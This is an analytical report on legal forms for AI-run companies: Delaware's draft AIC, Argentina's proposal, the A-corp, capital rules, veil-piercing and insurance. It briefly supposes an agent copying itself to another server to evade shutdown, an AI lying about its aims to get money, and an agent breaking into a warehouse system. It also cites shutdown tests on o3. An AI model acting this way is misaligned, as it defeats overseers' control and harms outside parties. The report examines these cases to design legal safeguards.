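On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that provides companies, bank accounts and wallets for AI agents, announced that an agent called Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. JBizNews reports that ClawBank pointed to the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. According to BlockEden.xyz, Manfred also completed the US tax authority's Form SS-4 online, received a tax number within seconds, opened an insured bank account and set up a wallet that could hold more than 30 cryptocurrencies. Justice Conder, the software developer behind ClawBank, calls the result a "zero-human company".

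Sources disagree about the human role in the company. BlockEden.xyz reports that no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times (2026) describes the method as legal if a human co-signs the initial filing, but does not name anyone who did. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* (2026), a blog post, names Conder as the company's legal guarantor and claims that Conder would be liable for its broken contracts and torts. None of the three reproduces the Ohio filing, the tax form, the bank's records or the guarantee.

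The rules suggest that a human was involved somewhere. As BlockEden.xyz itself points out, Form SS-4 requires a "responsible party" who is a human with a taxpayer number, and banks have to verify the people behind a business account. Either someone supplied their own details or the forms were inaccurate. *The One-Prompt Business*, in which the competitor Meow describes its own service, says that opening an account for an agent still requires a person's Social Security number, driving licence and selfie, and that fully automated LLC formation "doesn't exist yet". BlockEden.xyz also mentions a federal law that requires companies to report their owners, but the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it in March 2025.

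JBizNews reports that in a manifesto published before the Ohio registration, Manfred claimed to have a bank account. A company cannot open an account before it exists, so if the claim was true, the account presumably belonged to someone else.

Manfred is not a legal person, so it cannot own the LLC, although Claw Times says that it does. If Conder or someone else is the member, Aineko is an ordinary one-person company that lets software run its business, which needs no new legal theory. If Aineko has no member, it could become the first test of Bayern's argument. Aineko's successful paperwork does not set a legal precedent, despite the line "I am the precedent" in Manfred's manifesto. Only a court's decision can do that, and nobody can tell from the paperwork how a judge would treat the company.

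The guarantee matters more to a creditor than who filled in the forms. A guarantor promises a particular creditor to pay if the company does not, usually only for the debts the promise describes. If Conder had given the bank such a promise, it would not help a retailer whose chairs never arrived. Forming an LLC does not normally involve a guarantee to every creditor, so Rentier Digital's broad description needs a document to support it.

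Two of ClawBank's incorporated agents have since traded with each other. In July 2026 ClawBank and Shodai, a company that makes software for agreements, said that the agents had negotiated the price, deadline and terms of a contract for a logo, then signed it through an ordinary e-signature service. The signed document was linked to a smart contract designed to carry out its terms. Conder told Unchained that the agents' only goal was to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something."

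If each agent acted for a properly formed LLC, the contract is between two legal persons, and existing statutes on electronic agents cover it. A buyer who never received the logo could sue the selling company by name. The buyer would then have to find out whether that company had any assets, and a company that software formed in an afternoon may never have received more than a few dollars.

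## Company forms designed for AI agents

Most American states let an LLC start trading with a few dollars, but a new kind of company for AI agents, drafted by officials in Delaware, would have to keep a minimum amount of capital. Argentina's government has proposed a company that could have no human shareholders, and three academics have designed one that humans would own and AIs would run.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

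Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Only human beings can be directors of a Delaware corporation. A draft bill dated 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create a separate form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November. Legislators expect to consider it after they return in January, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

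An AIC would be a legal person with exactly one owner, called its member. The member chooses an AI agent as manager, and the agent runs the business without routine human supervision, keeping a signed record of every action. If the company loses its manager, the member must run it and appoint another AI agent within 30 days.

The draft makes the manager "an agent of the AIC", so the software would be an agent by statute, although the Restatement excludes programs. A court could then apply the rules on actual and apparent authority directly rather than by analogy. But the AI manager would still have nothing to pay with if it exceeded its authority.

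Under section 81-702 of the draft, only the member can bring a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. If the retailer refused to pay for its 600 chairs, an AI manager could send reminders, but the member would have to decide whether to sue. The manager would therefore have less power than some descriptions suggest. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), for example, says that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction.

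Government Technology reported that Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, had earlier said an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. The draft keeps some of them. The future member, or its authorized signatory, must sign the document that creates the AIC under penalty of perjury. During the trial, the member must also be a Delaware company or similar body, even though the general definition of a member includes individuals. Someone who wanted to own an AIC would first have to form an ordinary LLC to be its member.

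These rules would block most of Bayern's methods for leaving software in sole control of a company. An AIC without a member dissolves, and one AIC cannot be the member of another, so two AICs could not own each other. But the draft does not expressly prevent an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that is the member of a second AIC. The committee that admits companies to the trial would have to spot and refuse such an arrangement.

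### The capital test

An AIC is adequately capitalized if it meets five conditions:

- it can continue as a going concern
- it has enough capital for its kind of business
- it can pay its debts as they fall due
- its total assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, plus a minimum amount
- its cash and similar assets at least equal that minimum amount.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft contains no figure. A minimum of $1,000 would give the retailer little protection, while $1 million would keep most small businesses out.

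The member must provide the starting capital in cash or short-term securities, and add more whenever the AIC's capital falls below the required level. Under section 81-403, a creditor can enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf. The AIC cannot pay money out to its member if the payment would leave its capital below that level. Stablecoins do not clearly fit the draft's definition of cash, so an AIC that kept all its money in a stablecoin wallet might not meet the capital requirement even if it could pay every bill.

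### What the company knows and intends

Section 81-103 addresses the problem in *Quoine*, where the seller kept its windfall because no human on its side had known of the buyer's mistake. Under it, a court would presume that an AIC knows any fact that its AI agent possesses, retains or can derive from the agent's structure, abilities and training. The court would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee, much as Ayres and Balkin proposed.

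Suppose an AIC's agent charged the retailer $25,000 for a $100 chair after the buying agent lost its price lists. A model that can sell furniture can work out that the price is absurd. The court would presume that the AIC knew this, even if no human had seen the order. That presumption would help the retailer cancel the contract for mistake.

The presumption about knowledge could be too broad. A large model might be able to derive an obscure fact about a supplier from its training if asked exactly the right question, but it may never have used that fact in the transaction. The AIC could presumably offer evidence of this, although the draft gives no standard for rebutting the presumption. The presumptions do not extend to what the member knew, and it is unclear whether they cover claims under other laws, such as criminal fraud law.

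### When the member has to pay

Section 81-303 of the draft protects the member from the AIC's debts. If the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the act, a claimant cannot hold the member liable merely by arguing that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. If the AIC was undercapitalized, the claimant can make that argument but must still prove it. Press accounts usually overstate this exception by saying that a failure to fund the company makes the member liable.

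Even if an AIC is well funded, its member is liable in two cases. The first is if the member used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft counts a violation as willful if the violator should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, which is closer to carelessness than "willful" suggests. The second is if the member caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

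Section 81-302 also leaves the member liable under other law for its own conduct. For example, a customer could sue the member for negligence if the member gave a selling agent access to customers' bank accounts without testing the agent. Only the AIC would normally be liable for a claim based solely on the AI agent's carelessness.

### Seller B as an AIC

Suppose Seller B is an AIC and the Secretary of State has set the minimum at $10,000. Seller B met the minimum when it joined the trial but has since lost all but $1,000 of its money. Its agent takes the retailer's $20,000 deposit, spends it on advertising and computing, and delivers no chairs.

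| Moment | Assets | Debts | Assets must exceed | Member must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | $1,000 | $0 | $10,000 | Just over $9,000 |
| Deposit received | $21,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | Just over $9,000 |
| Deposit spent, no chairs | $1,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | Just over $29,000 |

The retailer could easily find a defendant. Seller B must have a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware, and that agent must keep contact details for a human representative of the member. If the retailer could not serve papers there, it could serve the Secretary of State instead.

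Seller B has only $1,000, but the retailer could enforce the member's duty to add capital. A payment of just over $29,000 would restore the company to the required level and enable it to refund the deposit. The money would go to Seller B, not directly to the retailer, so other creditors might claim some of it. Their claims would also increase the amount the member had to add.

Read literally, this requires the member to cover all of the AIC's losses, because every unpaid debt increases the shortfall. That is hard to reconcile with section 81-303, under which the member does not owe the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. The retailer could argue that a duty creditors can enforce would be pointless if limited liability cancelled it. The member could answer that nobody would form a limited liability company if they had to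 cover all its losses, and that it could end the duty by dissolving the company. The retailer has the better argument about a shortfall that arose before dissolution, because the draft expressly makes the member liable for required contributions. But the legislature should settle the point before it passes the bill.

Even when the member's duty is clear, a claimant can collect only what the member can pay. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft sets no continuing capital test for the member. If Seller B's member is an LLC with $500 left, the retailer can collect at most $1,500 from the two companies. The retailer would need separate grounds to hold the LLC's owners liable, such as evidence that they set up the scheme to steal deposits.

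The retailer would also have to sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes and sits without a jury. A $20,000 claim would otherwise be small enough for the state's Justice of the Peace Court, where people often appear without a lawyer. Legal fees could easily use up much of the deposit.

### Warnings, and the limit to business customers

Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must identify its member and give its registration number. It must explain that the state does not endorse it and that the liability shield applies, and say when the test will end and how to complain. It must also say that the Court of Chancery will hear any dispute. A counterparty that goes ahead after receiving these disclosures has legally agreed to that court's jurisdiction.

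In a deal between two agents, the warnings might reach only the retailer's software, but a court could still decide that the retailer had received them. The retailer could instruct its agent to stop whenever a seller announces that it is an AIC, or to require delivery before payment.

The required warnings do not include the company's capital, and the formation document cannot include it because the draft limits what that document may contain. The retailer could ask Seller B for its accounts but would have no public record to check them against.

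The draft lets participants test their AICs only with counterparties, which it defines as entities, not individuals. An AIC could therefore sell chairs to a furniture chain but not to a person shopping for a kitchen. This protects consumers from the experiment, but the trial would show little about how AI-run companies treat them. Outsiders could still be harmed. If an AIC's agent damaged a warehouse company's records, for example, the warehouse company would face the same liability shield without having been warned.

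### How Delaware could stop an AIC

The Secretary of State could immediately suspend an AIC's member from the trial and order the company dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the member had broken the law, was about to do so, or was acting against the interests of the state. A creditor, such as the retailer, could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital or acting unlawfully.

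Applicants must swear that they have the technical means to shut down their AI agent. This matters because dissolving a company does not switch off its software. If the agent had copied itself to another server and kept the wallet's keys, Seller B could disappear from the register while its agent went on taking deposits. The draft requires applicants to describe their emergency measures, but not to have them independently tested.

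Each test could last up to 24 months and the whole trial up to 30. The law would expire 36 months after enactment. A dissolved AIC can publish a notice that gives people with unknown claims three years to sue, so the deadline for some claims could fall after the law expires. The draft has no provision for this.

### Objections to the draft

Critics object mainly to the liability shield. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone. But John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join was the chance to test an autonomous entity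 with a liability shield.

The AIC can help or harm a claimant, depending on the alternative. If a solvent furniture firm stopped selling through an agent in the firm's own name and moved the sales to an AIC, its customers could no longer count on all of the firm's assets. But an AIC would be safer for them than an ordinary LLC that holds almost nothing, because the AIC has a capital test and must warn its customers. A business that mainly wanted to avoid paying could still choose the LLC, so the draft would do little to protect claimants from the worst operators unless Delaware also stops ordinary companies from handing control to AI agents.

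Applicants for an AIC, unlike people forming an LLC, can ask for exemptions from state laws, regulations and licensing rules. The committee may grant an exemption only if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. Two members of the state's AI committee told Spotlight Delaware that they could not predict which exemptions companies would want. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there was no overall plan for dealing with the fallout from AI-run companies.

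The trial's results would be harder to judge because records that companies submit to the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. State and federal agencies and foreign regulators could receive the records, but journalists and customers could not demand them. The committee must publish a final report, but not the records behind it. A customer that sued could still ask for the AIC's logs, but they might be gone by then. The member has to keep them for only two years after leaving the trial, and a buyer of goods usually has four years to sue.

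Courts could not review the committee's decisions to admit, reject or suspend a company. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee, appoint two of its ten voting members, set the minimum capital and make the first decision on suspensions. A member that objected to a suspension could appeal only to the committee. The chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, or a designee, would also have a vote, even though that court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery. Fast decisions are useful when an agent is causing harm, but they do not require a permanent ban on review, because a court could examine a suspension later while the AIC stayed closed.

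Norm Ai, which sells AI software for legal compliance, has also drawn criticism for its role. Its chief executive, John Nay, and Patibanda-Sanchez announced the proposal in a *Fortune* article that described the company as leading a public-private partnership to develop the framework for industry. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) pointed out that the official who would run the scheme had written the proposal with the founder of a firm helping to design it. The state declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements they had. This doesn't prove that the company shaped the bill for its own benefit, but publishing the agreements would make it easier to tell.

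Patibanda-Sanchez said a new kind of company could greatly increase Delaware's revenue. The draft sets an annual tax of $1,000 for each AIC, so 10,000 of them would add $10 million, or about half a percent of what Delaware already collects from companies. The state has more to gain from remaining the place where companies choose to register than from this tax.

On 26 October, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programmes. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

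### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's President Javier Milei proposed that AI agents or robots could own and run a company with no human shareholder or director, according to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, a summary of Milei's *Financial Times* article. In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), a June statement from the Office of the President answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Milei argued that someone cheated by an AI would be better off with a company whose assets they could claim than with no protection at all.

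The government's bill, sent to Congress in May as part of a replacement for the country's 1972 company law, kept more people involved. According to The Next Web, even the most autonomous version, modelled on a DAO, needs a human representative and a promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It also needs a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply. Legal commentators said directors would still be responsible for any AI they set up or oversaw.

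The promoter's liability might not help the retailer. Suppose Seller B were an Argentine company whose promoter ordered $3,000 of computing services to set it up, and the company's agent took the retailer's $20,000 deposit six months later. The computing supplier could claim against the promoter, but the deposit does not seem to be an obligation that arose at formation, so the retailer would probably have to recover it from the company's own assets.

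Milei's argument about assets is sound but incomplete. A registered company gives a claimant a defendant to sue and perhaps some property to seize. But a company can be a legal person and still have no money, and The Next Web does not mention a minimum capital requirement or a duty to replenish the company's funds like the one in Delaware's draft. Without such a rule, the retailer could be no better off than with the original Seller B.

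These details may change because the government decided in August to revise this part of the bill, which was still before Congress in late September.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues designed the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, so that AI agents could be traced to people and would respond to penalties imposed on the agents themselves. Like an AIC, an A-corp would be run by AIs and could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would have to be identifiable humans, who would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

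Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate. The owner would give it to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AIs. One might be able to accept orders below $5,000, while another could only answer questions about inventory. An act without the certificate would not count as the A-corp's.

The retailer's buying agent could check the certificate automatically before paying, which would have stopped the payment to Seller C. But the rule is harsh on a buyer that does not check. If an A-corp puts an uncertified selling program on its own website, a buyer could argue under the ordinary rules on apparent authority that the company had led it to trust the program. But if only certified acts counted, the A-corp could disown the sale. A court should keep the ordinary rules for that case, or companies could gain by leaving their agents uncertified.

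Arbel and colleagues also predict that the AIs in control of A-corps will sort themselves into stable units with coherent goals. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and the A-corp owns both, so the AI in charge has a strong reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that admit AIs with conflicting goals waste their assets and tend to fail. A fine on a coherent A-corp would set back the goals of the AIs that caused the harm, which would give them a reason to behave better.

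Part of this is plausible. Suppose an A-corp has $50,000 and its manager lets another AI choose suppliers. That AI favours a supplier that overcharges by $12 per chair, so the A-corp loses $12,000 on 1,000 chairs. A manager that watched the accounts would withdraw the permission, and an A-corp with a careless manager might go out of business.

But an A-corp can remove a bad buyer even if its remaining AIs do not share a goal. Human companies last for decades with employees who mainly want their salaries, because managers limit what each person can do and check the results. The A-corp's narrow permissions serve the same purpose. An AI that can only answer stock questions cannot empty the bank account, whatever its goals, so the manager has little reason to exclude it. A surviving A-corp might be well controlled without having coherent goals.

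The manager also needs lasting goals of its own and a way to recognise them in others. The shutdown tests on OpenAI's o3 suggest that such goals may be fragile. Two copies of one model can pursue different aims if they have different instructions, and an AI that wants access to the money can lie about its aims. Current agents also do not always protect their resources; Luna, for example, ran its shop at a loss. More capable agents may manage money better, but that alone would not make their goals stable.

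The sorting also depends on AIs being unable to get resources elsewhere. An agent with its own stablecoin wallet can buy computing power without an A-corp, and it may prefer to if A-corps have to pay fines. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough and discuss legal mandates. Even with a mandate, the sorting would happen partly through A-corps failing, and their customers would bear some of the losses.

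The prediction that agents in A-corps will sort themselves into groups with compatible goals rests on economic reasoning, not on experiments. Researchers could test it by giving groups of agents real budgets and different goals, letting them grant and withdraw permissions, and fining some groups for breaking rules. If the sorting works, groups should exclude agents with conflicting goals even when those agents are profitable, and fined groups should break fewer rules afterwards. Until an experiment shows this, the A-corp's certificate and identifiable owners would be better reasons for legislators to adopt it, because they do not depend on what AIs want.

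The table compares the three designs. The Argentine entries come from The Next Web's account of the May bill, except the one on dissolution, which comes from Milei's statement.

| | Delaware AIC | Argentine non-human corporation | A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One member, which must be a Delaware entity during the trial | Human shareholders optional | Identifiable humans |
| Capital | A minimum set by the Secretary of State, solvency tests and a duty to add money | No minimum mentioned | Holds its own assets; a minimum is not part of the core design |
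| Shield | Protects the member, except for fraud, willful violations and business outside the stated purpose; weaker if the AIC lacks capital | The promoter has unlimited liability for obligations at formation | Owners are responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented |
| Off-switch | The Secretary of State can suspend and dissolve it, a court can dissolve it, and the member must be able to terminate the agent | The law could dissolve it | Without the certificate it cannot act in law, but its software could keep running |

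## Limited liability, capital and insurance

A company of any legal form can be judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay the damages it owes. An owner with little to lose also has little reason to prevent harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard account of this problem.

### Why an owner with little to lose takes too little care

Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only the $30,000. The other $70,000 has no effect on how carefully that person behaves. In Shavell's model, the owner of a risky business therefore chooses the level of care that makes this sum as small as possible:

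cost of care + probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the assets at risk

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the owner's expected cost as x + p(x) min(y, h), where x is the cost of care, p(x) the probability of harm at that level of care, y the owner's assets and h the harm. Society bears all of the harm, so its expected cost is x + p(x)h. The owner's expected cost is lower than society's whenever the owner's assets are smaller than the harm.

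Suppose a company's AI agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $1,000,000 of harm to outsiders. Tests costing $8,000 a year would reduce the chance to 1 percent and the expected harm from $20,000 to $10,000, so they are worth their cost. But a company with only $50,000 can lose no more than that. The tests would reduce its own expected loss from $1,000 to $500 a year, which saves its owner much less than the tests cost.

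| Assets at risk | Expected saving from the tests | Does the owner pay $8,000 for them? |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | No |
| $50,000 | $500 | No |
| $400,000 | $4,000 | No |
| $800,000 | $8,000 | The owner breaks even |
| $1,000,000 or more | $10,000 | Yes |

The owner's interest matches society's only if the company has at least $800,000 in assets. In the table, the money for tests is separate from the assets at risk. If the company pays for the tests out of those assets, it has $8,000 less to lose in a lawsuit, and the threshold falls to $792,000.

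Low assets also affect whether the company runs the agent at all. If the agent earns $5,000 a year, the owner of the $50,000 company profits from running it untested, since the company's expected liability is only $1,000. Society bears $20,000 in expected harm for a $5,000 gain. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

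These figures assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that runs the tests owes nothing even if the harm occurs, so the tests save it the whole 2 percent of its assets. A company with more than $400,000 would gain by paying for them. Negligence therefore works better than strict liability against poorly funded defendants, provided that courts can tell which tests a reasonable company would run. But it still gives the company with $50,000 no financial reason to run the tests, and it does less to discourage the use of agents that are not worth running, because a careful owner pays for none of the remaining harm.

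An owner who expects to escape detection has a similarly weak motive. If victims find the owner only one time in twenty, a $1,000,000 liability has about as much influence as a $50,000 liability that the owner is sure to face. Economists used to treat the two problems as one, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction matters here because a legislature can order Seller B to hold more capital, but there is nobody at Seller C to receive such an order.

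### Splitting one business into twenty companies

Company law lets owners decide how much to put at risk. A furniture business with $1,000,000 could run twenty selling agents through one company, or form twenty companies with one agent and $50,000 each. The total capital is the same, but in the second arrangement a victim who suffers $1,000,000 of harm from one agent can reach only $50,000, and the owner no longer gains from the $8,000 tests.

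Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI makes splitting much easier, because owners can create AI entities at almost no cost. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, capital requirements for each entity then become ineffective. That would include a fixed minimum per company like the one in Delaware's draft. ACAMS Today, a magazine for financial crime specialists, similarly warns that AI agents could create hundreds of companies, each with limited liability.

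New York's taxi owners did the same thing without AI. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (Street, 1958), a cab knocked down a 39-year-old woman on 42nd Street and broke her pelvis in several places. The Ackerman family controlled 300 cabs through 150 companies, which shared garages, mechanics and officers. The company that owned this cab had two vehicles worth $2,300 each and a bond that paid at most $5,000 to one injured person. The family's representatives offered her $3,500 and said they could not offer more.

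In 1937, 380 companies owned the city's 8,424 fleet cabs, about 22 each. By 1958, 2,120 companies owned 6,816 cabs, about three each. Judge Street acknowledged that some owners wanted to save tax, but concluded that most were mainly trying to avoid paying accident victims. The taxi licences were worth about $17,000 each, and victims could not seize them. An AI-run company could protect its most valuable assets in a similar way by renting its model and software from its owner.

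Zucca finds that owners keep most of the liability shield even when each company holds a few units, which is consistent with the two-cab companies. A rule against single-agent companies would therefore achieve little.

### When courts make the owner pay

Courts sometimes disregard limited liability and make owners pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Judge Street thought the Ackermans might be personally liable but did not have to decide. He only moved the woman's case up the trial calendar, because the family had not made a serious offer.

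New York's highest court considered a similar arrangement in 1966. William Carlton had organised ten companies with two cabs each, and each cab carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the state required. The majority dismissed the claim against Carlton in the form the injured man had pleaded it. It reasoned that owning many small companies was not in itself an abuse, and that the legislature could raise the insurance requirement if it was too low.

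Judge Keating, dissenting in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, thought the legislature had set minimum insurance to help victims of people who could not afford more, not to protect owners who deliberately kept their companies poor and drained their income. He would have let courts hold an active shareholder liable if the company's capital could not meet the claims that were certain to arise in its ordinary business. He would have made exceptions for companies that could not afford more insurance and for those that started with enough money and later lost it.

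Under Keating's rule, the retailer would have a good claim against Seller B's owner if Seller B had started with $1,000 and taken $20,000 deposits from the beginning. Under the majority's approach, the retailer would need more, such as evidence that the owner used the company's wallet as their own. Judges may also ask why a business that chose to deal with Seller B did not check its finances first. The warehouse company could not have checked, since it never dealt with the company whose agent damaged its records.

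Outcomes in veil-piercing cases are hard to predict. For *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh classified 1,000 court opinions by hand and used them to train a program that classified 16,202 more. They found that a company's capital and whether it followed corporate formalities, such as keeping separate records, were both important, although a 2014 study had left them out of its explanation of the cases. Combinations of words and phrases in the opinions mattered more than any traditional factor.

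AI could make corporate formalities a poor test. An AI manager can write minutes for every decision and always keep two companies' accounts separate, even if both companies have almost no assets. Courts should give tidy records less weight when software produces them with almost no effort, and examine the companies' finances more closely.

Zucca proposes to remedy splitting more directly by adding up liability across entities under common control. The victim of one selling agent could then claim against the whole $1,000,000, and the owner would again have enough at stake to pay for the tests. Unlike a successful veil-piercing claim, this would leave the owner's house and savings protected.

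This has drawbacks. A bank that lent to one of the twenty companies would have to worry about accidents at the other nineteen, so it would charge more interest. Honest businesses also separate their ventures, for example so that a failed restaurant does not bring down a profitable hotel. And owners could register companies in their friends' names, so courts would have to investigate who controls the agents, the software and the bank accounts.

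Arbel and colleagues would give the owners of A-corps ordinary limited liability unless evidence weighed against it. Zucca's argument about splitting supports an exception for groups of A-corps with one owner, even if the owner of a single well-funded A-corp deserves the usual protection.

### One defect in twenty companies at once

Combining the companies' assets does little to help victims when all twenty companies fail together. If their agents run on the same model, one defect could make each of them cause $1 million of harm in the same week. The victims would lose $20 million, and the group would have $1 million to pay them, or five cents for every dollar of harm.

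The developer is in the best position to prevent such a defect, but Zucca says current liability rules make developers pay only a small fraction of the harm. Suppose a $100,000 evaluation would cut the chance of the defect from 2 percent to 1 percent, reducing the expected harm by $200,000. If the developer pays only 5 percent of the $19 million that the companies cannot cover, the evaluation saves it just $9,500.

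The 5 percent comes from securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make the lender keep at least 5 percent of the risk so that it has a reason to check the loans. Zucca compares the developer to the lender and the victims to the investors, except that the victims cannot price the risk they bear. By Zucca's calculation, the developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, the developer would have to bear the full harm that its defects cause.

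Developer liability would be expensive to apply. Victims would have to prove a defect, and one bad decision by an agent is not enough to prove one. Developers would raise their prices for careful customers as well as careless ones, or refuse customers they could not monitor. A small company that released an open model might be as judgment-proof as the businesses using it. Zucca would therefore also make developers hold capital to pay for the harm, but that requirement could leave the market to a few large companies.

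Depending on its design, a capital rule may also not reward a company for reducing risk. European insurance regulation requires insurers to hold enough capital to meet their obligations over the next year with 99.5 percent probability. Suppose a shared defect has a 0.4 percent chance of causing the $20 million loss in a given year, and there are no other risks. A company could meet the standard without holding any capital for that loss. Reducing the chance to 0.1 percent would reduce expected harm by $60,000 a year but would not lower the company's capital requirement.

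Zucca wants regulators to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent. For instance, a regulator could lower capital requirements for developers that pass particular safety tests. But it would need to know how much those tests reduce the chance of a rare failure, and there is little evidence on that yet.

### Requiring assets or insurance

A legislature could require every AI-run company to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance, as most American states do for drivers. Without a requirement, the companies most likely to need insurance have the least reason to buy it. For example, someone with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on liability they would never have had to bear.

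Insurance makes a company more careful only if the insurer can observe the care it takes. Suppose the company with $50,000 has to insure against the full $1,000,000 loss. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $20,000 without the tests and $10,000 with them. If the insurer can check whether the company runs the tests, the owner spends $8,000 on them to save $10,000 in premiums. If it cannot, the premium is the same either way, and the owner has even less reason to test than before, because the insurer pays for any accident.

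An asset requirement keeps the owner's money at risk. But an $800,000 minimum would exclude most small businesses, including some whose agents do more good than harm. Shavell concluded that the best insurance requirement is better than the best pure asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care the insured takes, and that either can be better when they cannot. An insurance requirement can also exclude people who cannot afford the premium, although a firm may be able to borrow against its expected profits to pay it.

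Shavell also argued that such requirements tend to do more harm than good when the only victims are a firm's own customers, because customers consider the risk before they buy. But they can do this only if they know about the risk. If the retailer knows that Seller B has only $1,000, it can refuse to pay in advance, but its buying agent may be unable to tell Seller B from Seller A. The case for compulsory insurance is strongest when the victims are outsiders such as the warehouse company, which was not a customer and so could not protect itself by refusing to buy.

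### What insurers cover and exclude

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI and often covered AI-related losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling AI liability insurance backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. That November, the press reported that insurers including AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

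In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what they remove:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
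- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

The definition in CG 40 47 includes any model that is trained on data and can create text or code, which describes nearly every current AI agent. The exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and insurers and customers will probably disagree about what that phrase covers. For example, if an agent drafts an order for a dangerous chemical, an employee approves it without reading it, and an accident results, both the agent and the employee have contributed to the harm.

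These forms take effect only when an insurer adds them to a policy. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most customers had not checked their cover.

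Cyber insurers have been less inclined to exclude AI. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, August 2026) reported that they were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applied. QBE, for example, said it would still cover a conventional cyber incident if AI had caused it. But cyber policies usually require a security event such as a break-in, and an agent can cause a loss without one by using access its owner gave it. Some insurers may decide that cyber policies don't cover a costly decision by an agent working as designed.

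Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI failures, such as poor performance and invented facts. The table shows where the losses in the earlier examples might fit, though actual coverage would depend on each policy's wording.

| Loss | Insurance that might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's agent orders $60,000 of chairs | A specific AI policy | A cyber insurer may say that a bad purchase is not a cyber event |
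| The agent breaks into the warehouse company's system | The retailer's cyber policy | The wording may not fit an attack by the customer's own software |
| A selling agent spreads lies about a rival | The seller's general liability policy | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would remove the cover |
| Seller B keeps the deposit | Insurance that the retailer buys against its suppliers' failure | Seller B's liability insurance would not normally pay its ordinary debts |

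Many insurance policies still do not address AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the market is split, with no clear standard, and that policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputed claims.

### Pricing losses that happen together

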